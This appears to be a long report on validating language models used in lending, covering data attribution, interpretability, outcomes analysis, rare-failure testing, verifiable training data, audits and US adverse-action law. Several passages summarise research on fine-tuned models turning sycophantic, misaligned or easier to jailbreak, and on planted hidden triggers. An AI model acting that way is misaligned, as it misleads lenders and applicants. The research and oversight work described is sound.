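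Mechanistic tools can suggest what a model will learn from a dataset without anyone specifying a misbehaviour to look for. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, ran sparse autoencoders on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and used statistical tests to find the features that distinguished them. Each feature is a hypothesis about what the model will learn. They applied this method to Dolci, a public dataset of such pairs, and found that training on it made a model easier to jailbreak and more sycophantic. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used activations in a similar way to predict how this kind of training would change a model's values. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

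A bank could try this on pairs of draft memos from which loan officers had picked the better draft. If the preferred drafts activated a feature for doubt about irregular income much more often than the rejected ones, the validator would have a specific concern to raise before training. The bank would still have to train the model and compare its memos on the same files before and after training to find out whether it had learned that doubt.

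## What the tools add to checking outputs against outcomes

A bank can confirm that its memo tool does not use postcodes and still not know whether the applicants the tool described as unreliable would have repaid. To find out, the bank needs outcomes analysis, which the Federal Reserve and OCC define as comparing a model's outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes" to judge how well the model serves its purpose. If errors stay outside the limits the bank has set, it may have to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

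Checking outputs against outcomes is simple for a model that predicts default. Suppose a bank sorts 9,000 borrowers into three grades, waits two years and counts the defaults. It has decided in advance to act if any grade's default rate exceeds the predicted rate by more than two standard errors, which is roughly the largest gap that chance would usually produce.

| Grade | Borrowers | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Threshold | Action |
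|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% | None |
| B | 3,000 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.6% | None |
| C | 1,000 | 8.0% | 11.5% | 9.7% | Investigate, then recalibrate or rebuild |

If the model still ranks borrowers correctly within grade C, the bank may only need to raise the predicted rate to about 11.5%. Otherwise, it probably has to rebuild the model. These thresholds assume that borrowers default independently. That assumption fails in a recession, so a real bank would need wider limits.

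### Why text is harder to score

The bank can test a language model that assigns risk grades in the same way. A memo that calls an applicant "unreliable" is harder to score, because the word could mean that the applicant will default, pay late or change jobs often. The bank has to choose one meaning before it looks at the results, or almost any later event will seem to confirm the memo.

Often there is no later event to check the memo against. If the officer refuses the loan because of the memo, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so the bank mostly sees outcomes for people the model described favorably. Scorecards have this problem too. A lender can reduce it by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but it will probably lose money on some of those loans.

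Banks can instead have people or other models grade the text. This is much faster, but it measures agreement with the grader. Even graders that usually agree can support different conclusions. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026), three language models judged the same answers in an experiment on harmful training data. The scores from two of them had a correlation of 0.95, but only one of the two sets showed a small benefit from deleting some of the data.

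The same model may also summarise complaints and draft letters. Each use needs its own outcome to check against and its own threshold, because a good record on complaints isn't evidence that the model does well on credit memos.

### Treating one answer as a sample

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose running each prompt many times, grouping the answers by meaning and recording the share of each group. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of answer $i$ under two conditions, such as two wordings of a prompt, the total variation distance between them is

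$$D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two conditions have no answers in common. A bank needs only the model's responses to calculate it, so the method works on a rented model.

In one experiment, researchers asked a small Gemini model to classify a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt included the rules, under which this borrower's debt ratio of 40% means medium risk. The researchers tried five wordings of the request, 100 times each, at three levels of randomness. The share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording, and telling the model to review the ratio sometimes lowered it.

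With one wording, some responses began with "High risk" and then changed to the correct classification. Accuracy with that wording is 100% when the whole response is counted, but these responses become errors if only the first classification is. A bank would have to know which part its officers or software use.

The correct answer here came from a rule in the prompt, so the experiment tested whether the model followed instructions, not whether the borrower would repay. The framework complements outcomes analysis by showing how much a single answer depends on chance, but a model can give the same wrong grade 100 times out of 100. To compare the model's answer with repayment, the bank has to keep the memo the officer read, because running the prompt again may produce a different one.

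### From a wrong output to its cause

Outcomes analysis checks whether a model was right, while attribution is used to explain why it behaved as it did. The influence formula uses no record of who repaid, so it ranks training examples the same way whether a grade was right or wrong. It would produce a ranking even if grade C had failed only because unemployment rose. Attribution therefore can't replace outcomes analysis, but it may help once outcomes analysis has found an error.

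Suppose seasonal workers whom the memo tool graded as high risk turn out to repay as often as other borrowers. The bank could use attribution as follows:

1. Collect past files that show the error, and set some aside for the final test.
2. Rank the fine-tuning memos by their influence on the wrong grades.
3. Remove or correct the highest-ranked memos.
4. Retrain the model several times, and also retrain it with the same number of random memos changed.
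5. Test the new models on the files set aside, and check that other tasks haven't suffered.

The comparison with random memos is needed because retraining on less data can change the behaviour whatever the bank removes.

Goodfire completed these steps on OLMo 2 7B when it traced harmful compliance to mislabelled pairs of answers. Removing the flagged pairs didn't hurt the model's scores on tests of maths, instruction following or needless refusals. Swapping the pairs' labels instead of removing them slightly lowered the maths score. However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that filtering with the same method did not remove a model's tendency to agree with users. This is probably because no small set of examples had taught the model to do so.

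In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A grading model then rated about 45% of its answers to 44 broader questions as misaligned. The researchers scored each example's influence, removed a fifth of the examples, and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth hardly changed the rate, and neither did removing the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful.

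The scores therefore contained information about which examples mattered, but no bank would accept a repair that left 40% of answers misaligned. All the training examples were bad advice, so the model could still learn the behaviour from the 80% that remained.

Attribution has also worked on factual errors planted in training data, such as a claim that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that the model repeated such errors less often after it was retrained without the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name. Rosser and Lee, however, mostly failed to remove broad behaviours this way.

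At the third step, correcting the data may be better than removing it, as Luo and colleagues found when they rewrote influential examples. Epifano tested this on Qwen2.5-14B with a random quarter of the bad medical advice in the training data, so the result doesn't depend on attribution. The model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time with the original data, 26.8% after deletion and 19.5% after correction. Correction also improved its answers to other medical questions.

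Epifano then tried to repair an already misaligned model by training it a little further. Training on correct answers to the questions that originally had bad answers worked about as well as training on correct answers to other medical questions. So a developer may be able to repair some errors without knowing which examples caused them. A bank would still want to know the cause if the same memos were going to train its next model.

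In all these studies, researchers could find the failure within minutes by reading the text or having a model grade it. None of the studies began with an error that only later events revealed. A lender can shorten the wait for outcomes by running the retrained model on past applicants whose repayment is known, provided their files weren't used in training.

### How many clean tests a rare failure needs

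Some errors are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. If a model fails at a rate $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the bank then needs about 47,000 tests. At 50,000 applications a year, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would affect about five applicants.

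Generating 30,000 memos costs little, but a person checking them at five minutes each would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. Another language model could do the checking, but if it misses half of the failures, the bank needs twice as many tests to get the same bound.

The tests also have to be independent. Running 300 files 100 times each produces 30,000 memos, but if failures depend on something unusual in the applicant's file, the bank has tested only 300 cases and can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that for a very cautious assessor, more tests without a failure can eventually reduce confidence, because a very long run of successes can be a sign that the tests are nearly copies of one another.

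Repeated runs are still useful for finding rare answers to a particular prompt. In a second experiment, on recommending music albums, Garcia-Lorite and Merino saw seven different answers in 50 runs of one prompt and eleven in 300.

### Whether internal evidence could justify fewer tests

Engineers who assess safety-critical software sometimes count other evidence alongside test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes an assessor who starts 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, partly because the developers worked to a strict safety standard. The assessor updates that confidence after each test, using the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with the starting confidence. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), high initial confidence could reduce the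 failure-free driving needed to assess a self-driving car to a feasible amount.

Suppose mechanistic evidence makes a validator 90% sure that the memo tool never makes a certain error. If it does make the error, it does so once in 10,000 memos. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the tool has the fault is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-p)^n}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}, \qquad p = 0.0001.$$

The validator's doubt falls to 5% after about 7,500 tests, a quarter of the original number. Reaching 5% takes about 29,400 tests if the validator starts out only 50% sure, and none if the validator starts out 95% sure.

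The whole saving depends on the 90% figure, which somebody has to justify. One way would be to apply the same internal check to many models whose failure rates are known from very large numbers of tests. If at least nine in ten of the models that passed were free of the fault, the validator would have a basis for the figure. No such record seems to exist for language models used in lending. The check would also have to cover every route to the error, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) shows how hard it is to estimate the frequency of even one precisely defined output.

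Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, and chose next tokens that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They gave each method 65,536 runs of the model to estimate how often a token appeared, and checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. Another method splits activations into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and recombines them into billions of artificial activations. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually the better of the two.

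*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) drops the independence assumption. In each of several stages, its method keeps the activations closest to producing the rare token and varies them. It then multiplies the stages' probabilities, so six stages at 1 in 10 each would give 1 in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the earlier activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The earlier method tends to overestimate rare failures, which a cautious validator might prefer.

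These methods could eventually replace some tests, but an unfair memo is more than a single token, and a bank's model has far more than four layers. Parulekar and Liu's estimates also depend on how well their method describes the model's normal activations. For now, a bank could use internal signals to choose which memos people read first. The $3/n$ rule wouldn't apply to memos chosen that way, because they aren't a random sample.

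### Monitoring when the model itself changes

The Federal Reserve and OCC say ongoing monitoring should catch changes in, among other things, products, clients and market conditions. A bank using a language model also has to watch for updates by the vendor.

Fraud detection is easier to monitor, because investigators can eventually label many transactions as fraudulent or legitimate. Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, tested two kinds of fraud model on transactions from a later period than their training data, using AUROC to measure how well each model ranked fraudulent transactions above legitimate ones. AUROC fell from 0.9205 to 0.8579 for a neural network that reads transactions in sequence, but by only 0.0017 for XGBoost, a model made of decision trees. Uddin recommends tracking AUROC every month and setting triggers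 for retraining. A bank that did this could notice the neural network's decline without examining its internals.

For a memo tool, the bank could keep a fixed set of files and run them again every month. Suppose the model graded one file as medium risk in 90 of 100 runs and high risk in the other 10, and after an update the split is 70 to 30. The total variation distance is 0.20, while two batches from an unchanged model would typically differ by about 0.03. The bank would then know that the model had changed, but not whether it had improved. Because the files stay the same, the bank would still have to wait for repayments to detect a change in the borrowers.

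An update can also make earlier attribution results unreliable. Paulo and colleagues computed influence scores with one model and used them to filter training data for others, including Qwen and Llama models. The scores helped, but less than scores computed with the model being retrained. So after an update, a bank could use an old ranking as a rough guide to which memos to reread, but it would need to compute new scores before deciding which to remove.

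Mechanistic findings may fail more seriously. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes two fine-tuned versions of the same 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical version's own misalignment direction from its activations made it behave better, but removing the code version's direction from them made it behave worse. A bank that suppresses a harmful direction in its memo tool would need to test that control again after every update.

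Internal changes would be useful to monitor if they revealed a problem before the memos got worse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for such early signs while training models to become misaligned and then aligned again. It tracked the size of the gradients and the similarity between successive versions of the added parameters. These signals sometimes shifted, but not reliably when the behaviour did, and the internal representations kept moving back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. An alarm based on these signals could therefore miss important changes or give false warnings.

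A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can avoid surprise updates by keeping the same weights. It can choose when to switch to a new version, and can run both versions on the same applicants before it does.

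## Whether independent reviewers can check and contest the evidence

The people who build a memo tool can test it thoroughly and still overlook a fault, because they want the tool to launch. To prevent this, supervisors rely on effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies treat such challenge as part of sound practice throughout a model's life, from development to ongoing monitoring.

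The 2011 guidance listed competence, incentive and influence instead. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that challenge is an adversarial process rather than a review of documents, and loses its value if any of the three is missing. Incentive is a stricter condition than independence. A validator who reports to a different manager from the developers is independent, but has little reason to examine models closely if the bank rewards validators for clearing them quickly.

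Reviewers who are both expert and independent are hard to find for attribution and mechanistic tools. Few people at a bank can judge an influence score, and those who can have probably helped to build the model. A bank can hire outside reviewers, but the agencies would still expect it to oversee the reviewers' work.

Several other kinds of review look similar. In a peer review, a colleague checks the developer's work, but the two often report to the same manager. Internal audit examines whether the bank's validation process is rigorous, and the agencies say it generally wouldn't repeat the validation. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red team might find ten ways to make the memo tool insult an applicant. That is useful evidence, but the team may have no power to delay the launch and hasn't judged whether the design suits lending.

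Banks may also use AI agents to read a developer's submission, run tests and draft findings. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) argues that an agent must never have the authority to waive a test or approve a model, so a person must hold that authority. It also warns against comparing agents with manual validation, because much of the improvement may come from digitised records and scripted tests. To find out whether an agent adds any challenge, a bank should compare it with the same scripts run without the agent.

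### Results that a second party can contest

Suppose the developers of the memo tool report that attribution traced the word "unreliable" to 40 old memos. A validator with the same weights, memos and code can rerun the calculation. This would catch a mistake such as using the wrong checkpoint, but it wouldn't show whether the method suits the problem, because the same code gives the same ranking either way.

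To dispute the result, the validator has to change something the developers chose, such as how they measured the behaviour. The validator also needs a test that would come out differently if the developers were wrong. One such test is to retrain the model several times without the 40 memos and several times without 40 random ones. If the word becomes equally rare in both cases, the developers' claim fails. A validator who can't retrain can only judge whether the list looks plausible, and it nearly always will, because memos about seasonal workers look relevant whatever their effect on the model.

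Claims about a model's internals are easier to contest. If the developers say that a feature for employment gaps produced the word, the validator can suppress that feature, suppress random directions of the same size, and compare the results. But the validator needs the developers' sparse autoencoder as well as the model's weights. A validator who trained a new autoencoder might never find the disputed feature, because the features depend partly on the random seed.

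### Four levels of access

A reviewer's ability to contest the evidence depends on their access to the model and its training process. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma distinguish models whose whole training process is public, models with public weights, and models available only through an interface. A bank that fine-tunes a model with public weights creates a fourth case, because it has all the fine-tuning data but perhaps none of the data from earlier stages.

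| Access | Examples | Attribution | Mechanistic tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's commercial GPT models | None | None |
| Weights | Llama, Qwen | Gradient similarity, but only for texts the reviewer supplies | Probes, autoencoders, attribution graphs, interventions |
| Weights and fine-tuning data | Llama or Qwen after a bank fine-tunes it on its own memos | Gradient similarity, EK-FAC, datamodels, SOURCE and MAGIC, for the fine-tuning data | The same, plus comparisons before and after fine-tuning |
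| Everything, including pretraining data and checkpoints | OLMo, Pythia | All methods, including OLMoTrace and TrackStar on the pretraining data, if the reviewer has enough computing power | The same, at any published checkpoint |

A reviewer with only an interface can still contest the model's answers by editing files, repeating prompts and comparing grades with repayments, but cannot check an attribution report the vendor sends. There is a partial exception when the vendor lets customers fine-tune a model through the interface. The bank could then build a datamodel without seeing the weights, because that requires only leaving out groups of memos and paying for new runs.

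A reviewer who has the model's weights can compute the gradient for any text, such as a published underwriting manual, and compare it with the gradient for the disputed memo. This comparison estimates how training on the manual would change the model, but it doesn't show that the developer used the manual.

Reviewers who also have the fine-tuning data can use most attribution methods. Schoenegger and Roth could run the same twelve methods on OLMo, Qwen and Llama because they fine-tuned all the models themselves on public datasets. This is the most practical level of access for a bank to contest a claim about data, because it can afford to repeat a fine-tuning run.

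Reviewers of fully open models are limited by computing power. EleutherAI, a research group, publishes the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, so in principle anyone can replay the training. A bank could search the training data of OLMo, another fully open model, for a phrase in seconds, but it couldn't afford to pretrain the model again without the documents it found. The strongest commercial models are closed, so a bank that wants evidence it can check may have to accept a weaker model.

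### When the vendor withholds code or data

The principles of SR 26-2 apply even when a vendor withholds its code or data. The bank or an outside party can validate the model, and the bank can use ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis to check that it stays accurate and fit for purpose. A bank that has customised the model should document, justify and evaluate the changes.

This passage applies to language models only by analogy, because the guidance excludes generative AI. The analogy works well for customisation, since a bank that fine-tunes a model on 20,000 memos has made a large adjustment and has everything it needs to justify it. The analogy works less well for the vendor's development data. The vendor of a loan-default model might describe its data as two million car loans from 2015 to 2022, and a validator could compare those borrowers with the bank's own. A validator would have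 nothing to compare if the vendor of a language model described its data as public web pages, licensed text and synthetic text.

A validator also has no authority outside the bank. The validator can get the bank's developers to change an in-house scorecard that treats seasonal workers unfairly. If a vendor's language model has the same problem, the validator can get the bank to change its prompts, add a human review or drop the product, but the vendor may have thousands of other customers and no reason to retrain the model. A bank has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can still ask for advance notice of updates, a fixed version of the model and access for an outside assessor.

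According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework for examiners lets banks adjust how independent their checks are based on how much they rely on outside models. A bank could read this as permission to do less checking of the models it knows least about.

### Choosing the method that gives the convenient answer

Different kinds of attribution methods agree little about which documents matter, so a developer could try several and report whichever suits it. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claims about the data, even when other methods give negative results.

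Suppose an old underwriting manual taught a model to call seasonal workers unreliable, and each attribution method has a 20% chance of missing the manual. If a vendor that wants to clear the manual tries four independent methods, the chance that at least one misses it is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. With twelve methods, it is 93%. Real methods aren't fully independent, since those that use the same kind of information tend to agree. But the vendor can also get more tries by varying the wording of the query, the random seed and the number of top documents it reports.

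An honest developer can mislead a reviewer as badly as a dishonest one by adjusting the settings until the results make sense and then stopping.

The usual remedy in other sciences is to fix the analysis in advance. The developer and the validator would agree on the output to explain, the method, the cut-off and the retraining test before anyone computes a score, and the developer would report every run. Letting the validator make these choices would be better still. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors of AI companies define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has selected. If different kinds of methods disagree about a document, the bank has a good reason to retrain the model without it.

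### Checking whether someone has altered the scores

Developers can also manipulate attribution scores, and a simple accuracy check may not reveal it. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, studied how a reviewer with little computing power could check scores from a developer with much more. Their main example is a market where buyers pay people for data according to its attribution scores, which gives buyers a motive to cheat. A vendor facing questions about its lending model has a similar motive.

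Let $x$ record which training examples are in a random subset, with $+1$ for each example included and $-1$ for each one left out. Let $f(x)$ be the output of a model trained on that subset, and let $\mathbf{a}$ be the reported scores. The scores' prediction error is

$$\text{mse}(\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f(x) - \mathbf{a}^{\top}x)^2\big].$$

A reviewer can estimate the attribution scores' error by training models on a few random subsets of the training data, but doesn't know what error to expect, which makes it hard to set a limit for accepting the scores. In one example, the reported scores have an error of 0.22, and a reviewer might accept them without knowing that the best possible scores have an error of 0.022.

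Karchmer and colleagues therefore propose checking how far the scores fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{mse}(\mathbf{a}) - \min_{\mathbf{a}'} \text{mse}(\mathbf{a}') \le \varepsilon.$$

The reviewer can estimate the smallest possible error without finding the scores that achieve it. In the full protocol, the developer does part of the work and the reviewer spot-checks it. The number of models the reviewer has to train grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ requires about four times as many models. This number doesn't depend on the number of training examples. Computing the scores by retraining takes far more work. Karchmer and colleagues cite a study that trained three million small image classifiers to compute scores this way.

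The reviewer still needs the training set and the ability to retrain, so the protocol suits a fine-tuned model much better than a rented one. It also checks the scores collectively rather than individually. If each example has an even chance of being in a subset, the shortfall equals the sum of the squared errors in the scores. With a tolerance of 0.01, the score for one document could therefore be wrong by 0.1 if all the others were right, and an error of that size may decide a dispute about that document.

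An honest developer could also fail the test. If it has only enough compute for influence functions, its scores may be so far from the best possible ones that the reviewer would reject them, just as if someone had altered them. This is acceptable for a bank, since scores that inaccurate would be poor evidence anyway.

### Verifying what data a model was trained on

All of these checks assume that the developer has handed over the real training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. In their version, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data, the training code and the checkpoints. Rerunning everything would take as much computing as the original training, so the verifier uses several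 partial tests.

One test is to retrain a few segments between checkpoints and see whether the weights come out nearly the same. Another uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it and then gradually forgets it. For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a set of texts kept out of training. If the developer says it used $d$ between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, $M$ should jump at the seventh. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the text.

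The developer must also derive the starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the data. This stops a developer from working backwards from the real weights to a false dataset that seems to produce them.

Choi and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. When run on 1% of the data, the new tests took only 1.3% as much computing as training. The tests could distinguish honestly reported segments from ones where the developer had secretly skipped even a small share of the data.

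Secret additions are harder to find, because the verifier can't test for text it has never seen. Retraining a segment reveals them, and large additions cause a suspicious jump in the weights. But if a developer added a modest amount of text to one of 18 segments and the verifier retrained two at random, the verifier would have an 11% chance of catching it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find small additions, such as a few copyrighted books or examples that plant a hidden trigger. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from grades on its own answers, because nobody knows that data in advance. Developers of commercial chatbots rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

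#### Recording every training step

At each training step, Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, adds a fingerprint of the parameters and the data to a signed chain of records. It also replays a random sample of steps to check that the stated data produced the stated change in the parameters. Anyone can later query the chain to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

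The detection rate depends on how many steps a developer falsifies. If the software replays each step with probability $p$, it replays at least one of $k$ false steps with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. At the 1% rate that Liu and Sharma used, that probability is 95% for 300 false steps and about 10% for ten. They report that detection is nearly certain for secret changes large enough for a meaningful attack on the model.

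The program that signs the records runs on the developer's own machines, so a verifier has to trust that the developer can't tamper with it. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obscuring its code, and call this an engineering assumption. A slower version relies on cryptographic proof instead. A query also covers only the exact text. If a developer trained on a paraphrase of an underwriting manual, a search for the original would correctly find nothing.

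#### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing proof systems for AI by what they certify. Some prove that a particular model produced a given output. Others prove that every training step used the stated data, or that training had a particular property, such as a declared amount of noise added to protect privacy.

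The first kind would help a bank that rents its memo tool. The vendor would publish a commitment, which is a code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and would prove that each memo came from those weights. The bank would then know it is still using the version it validated.

Proofs of training take much more computing. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months to prove. Proving fine-tuning is more practical if only a small set of added parameters changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that shows, without revealing the examples, that a developer fine-tuned a model only on permitted data, in the declared order and with the declared settings. A vendor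 could use such a proof to show that one bank's loan files were not used to fine-tune another bank's model.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves how the finished model performs rather than how it was trained. The developer first commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to them. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts. The measure can also be a gap between two groups, such as files from seasonal workers and files from other applicants. For the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers, producing a proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than half a second. But the proof doesn't show what data the model learned from.

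Even a perfect certificate of the training data would leave most of the validator's questions unanswered. It could prove that the old underwriting manual was in the data, but not that the manual affected any memo. If the data stay hidden, the validator also can't judge whether they are accurate or fair. Verifying the data is most useful as a first step, since there is little point in computing influence scores for a dataset the developer may have falsified.

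### Why developers keep their data secret

Developers have several reasons for secrecy. Training data and weights are expensive to produce, and a competitor could profit from either. Privacy law restricts who may see some datasets, and models can memorise and reveal personal details. Copyright owners have sued several AI companies over training text, so a detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Brundage and colleagues add that leaks could help thieves or saboteurs, that export controls may bar some foreign nationals from seeing some information, and that companies may fear leaks through an auditor who also works for a competitor.

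These are mostly reasons not to publish the data, and they are weaker reasons to withhold it from an assessor who has a duty of secrecy. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that a trust that licenses text to developers could check their training itself or appoint third-party verifiers with a legal duty of confidentiality. Encryption doesn't remove the need to trust the verifier, who has to decrypt the weights to rerun the training.

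#### Supervised access and outside assessors

Companies considering a merger share secrets through "clean rooms", isolated environments where a few approved people can study confidential files. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI, in which auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor where an auditor can run tests without seeing the model's weights or revealing the tests to the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

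In a dispute about credit memos, a clean room would have to let the assessor choose the query, run a second attribution method and, if possible, retrain part of the model, as well as read documents. If the assessor could only read documents, the developer would still control what evidence is produced.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and take most of what the company says at face value. At the second, they spend months gathering their own evidence and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. At the third, they have continuous access, including to training data. At the fourth, they could detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000–$600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million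 dollars a year for the third and fourth. In January 2026, they considered the fourth level infeasible and the third very difficult at best.

A bank could learn a lot from such an audit, but these audits cover safety and security across a whole company and wouldn't necessarily test how a memo tool treats seasonal workers. Independence is also a problem if the developer pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor. At the third level, they want someone other than the developer to pay. They also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A bank could likewise treat missing evidence about a vendor's model as a weakness of the model.

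#### Pooled validation and public summaries

Several banks that use the same vendor model could hire one assessor together. If 20 banks split a $1 million assessment equally, each would pay $50,000. Together they would also have more influence over the vendor than any one bank has, which would partly make up for a validator's lack of authority outside the bank. The assessor could examine the shared model and its data, while each bank validated its own prompts, fine-tuning and use. The banks could also pool repayment records for groups too small for any one bank to study, if privacy and competition law allowed it.

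The main danger is that an error by the shared assessor would affect all 20 banks at once. The banks could reduce this risk by having a second assessor repeat a sample of the work, and by giving every bank the full results so that its own validators could challenge them.

Reviewers can start with the EU's public summaries of training content, which they can read without special access. A validator who sees a personal finance forum among the listed web domains can write test files that use the forum's slang for people with irregular incomes. But an outsider cannot confirm that the list is complete. A certificate like the one from Witnesses could help by letting the validator check whether particular pages from the forum were in the training data.

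## A lending case worked through: which gaps should stop a deployment

Larkfield Bank, its applicants, and all its figures are invented. The bank receives 50,000 consumer loan applications a year, most in the US and some through a branch in Austria, and wants to use a language model to read them. The model could summarize each application for a loan officer, recommend approval or refusal, or decide alone.

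The bank could rent a closed vendor model through an interface or build an in-house model by fine-tuning the fully open OLMo on 20,000 of its own credit memos. Larkfield's validator has to say which of the six combinations the bank can use.

### What the law requires a lender to explain

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and national origin, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. It also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it can state its reasons in the adverse-action notice or tell the applicant there how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or get a high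 enough score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* is its official interpretation of the notice rule in Regulation B. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can just state "length of residence."

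The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex algorithms. It says a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate reasons, and cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. A footnote adds that a lender must be able to validate any method that approximates the model's reasons after the fact. In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders using AI not to rely on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms when the listed reasons are inaccurate.

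The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general reasons, such as lighter compliance burdens and less enforcement, and identifies no error in either circular. It calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The circulars were never binding, and the Act, the regulation and the official interpretation remain in force after the withdrawal, with no exception for complex models. The point about sample forms is also in Regulation B itself, where the CFPB gives the example of a lender that considers only bank references and should therefore give "insufficient bank references" as the reason, not "insufficient credit references". The research organisation FinRegLab (2026) also treats accurate notices as a duty for lenders that use machine-learning models, and advises them to validate each explanation technique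 in the setting where they use it. Federal enforcement has weakened, but states, other federal agencies and refused applicants can still act.

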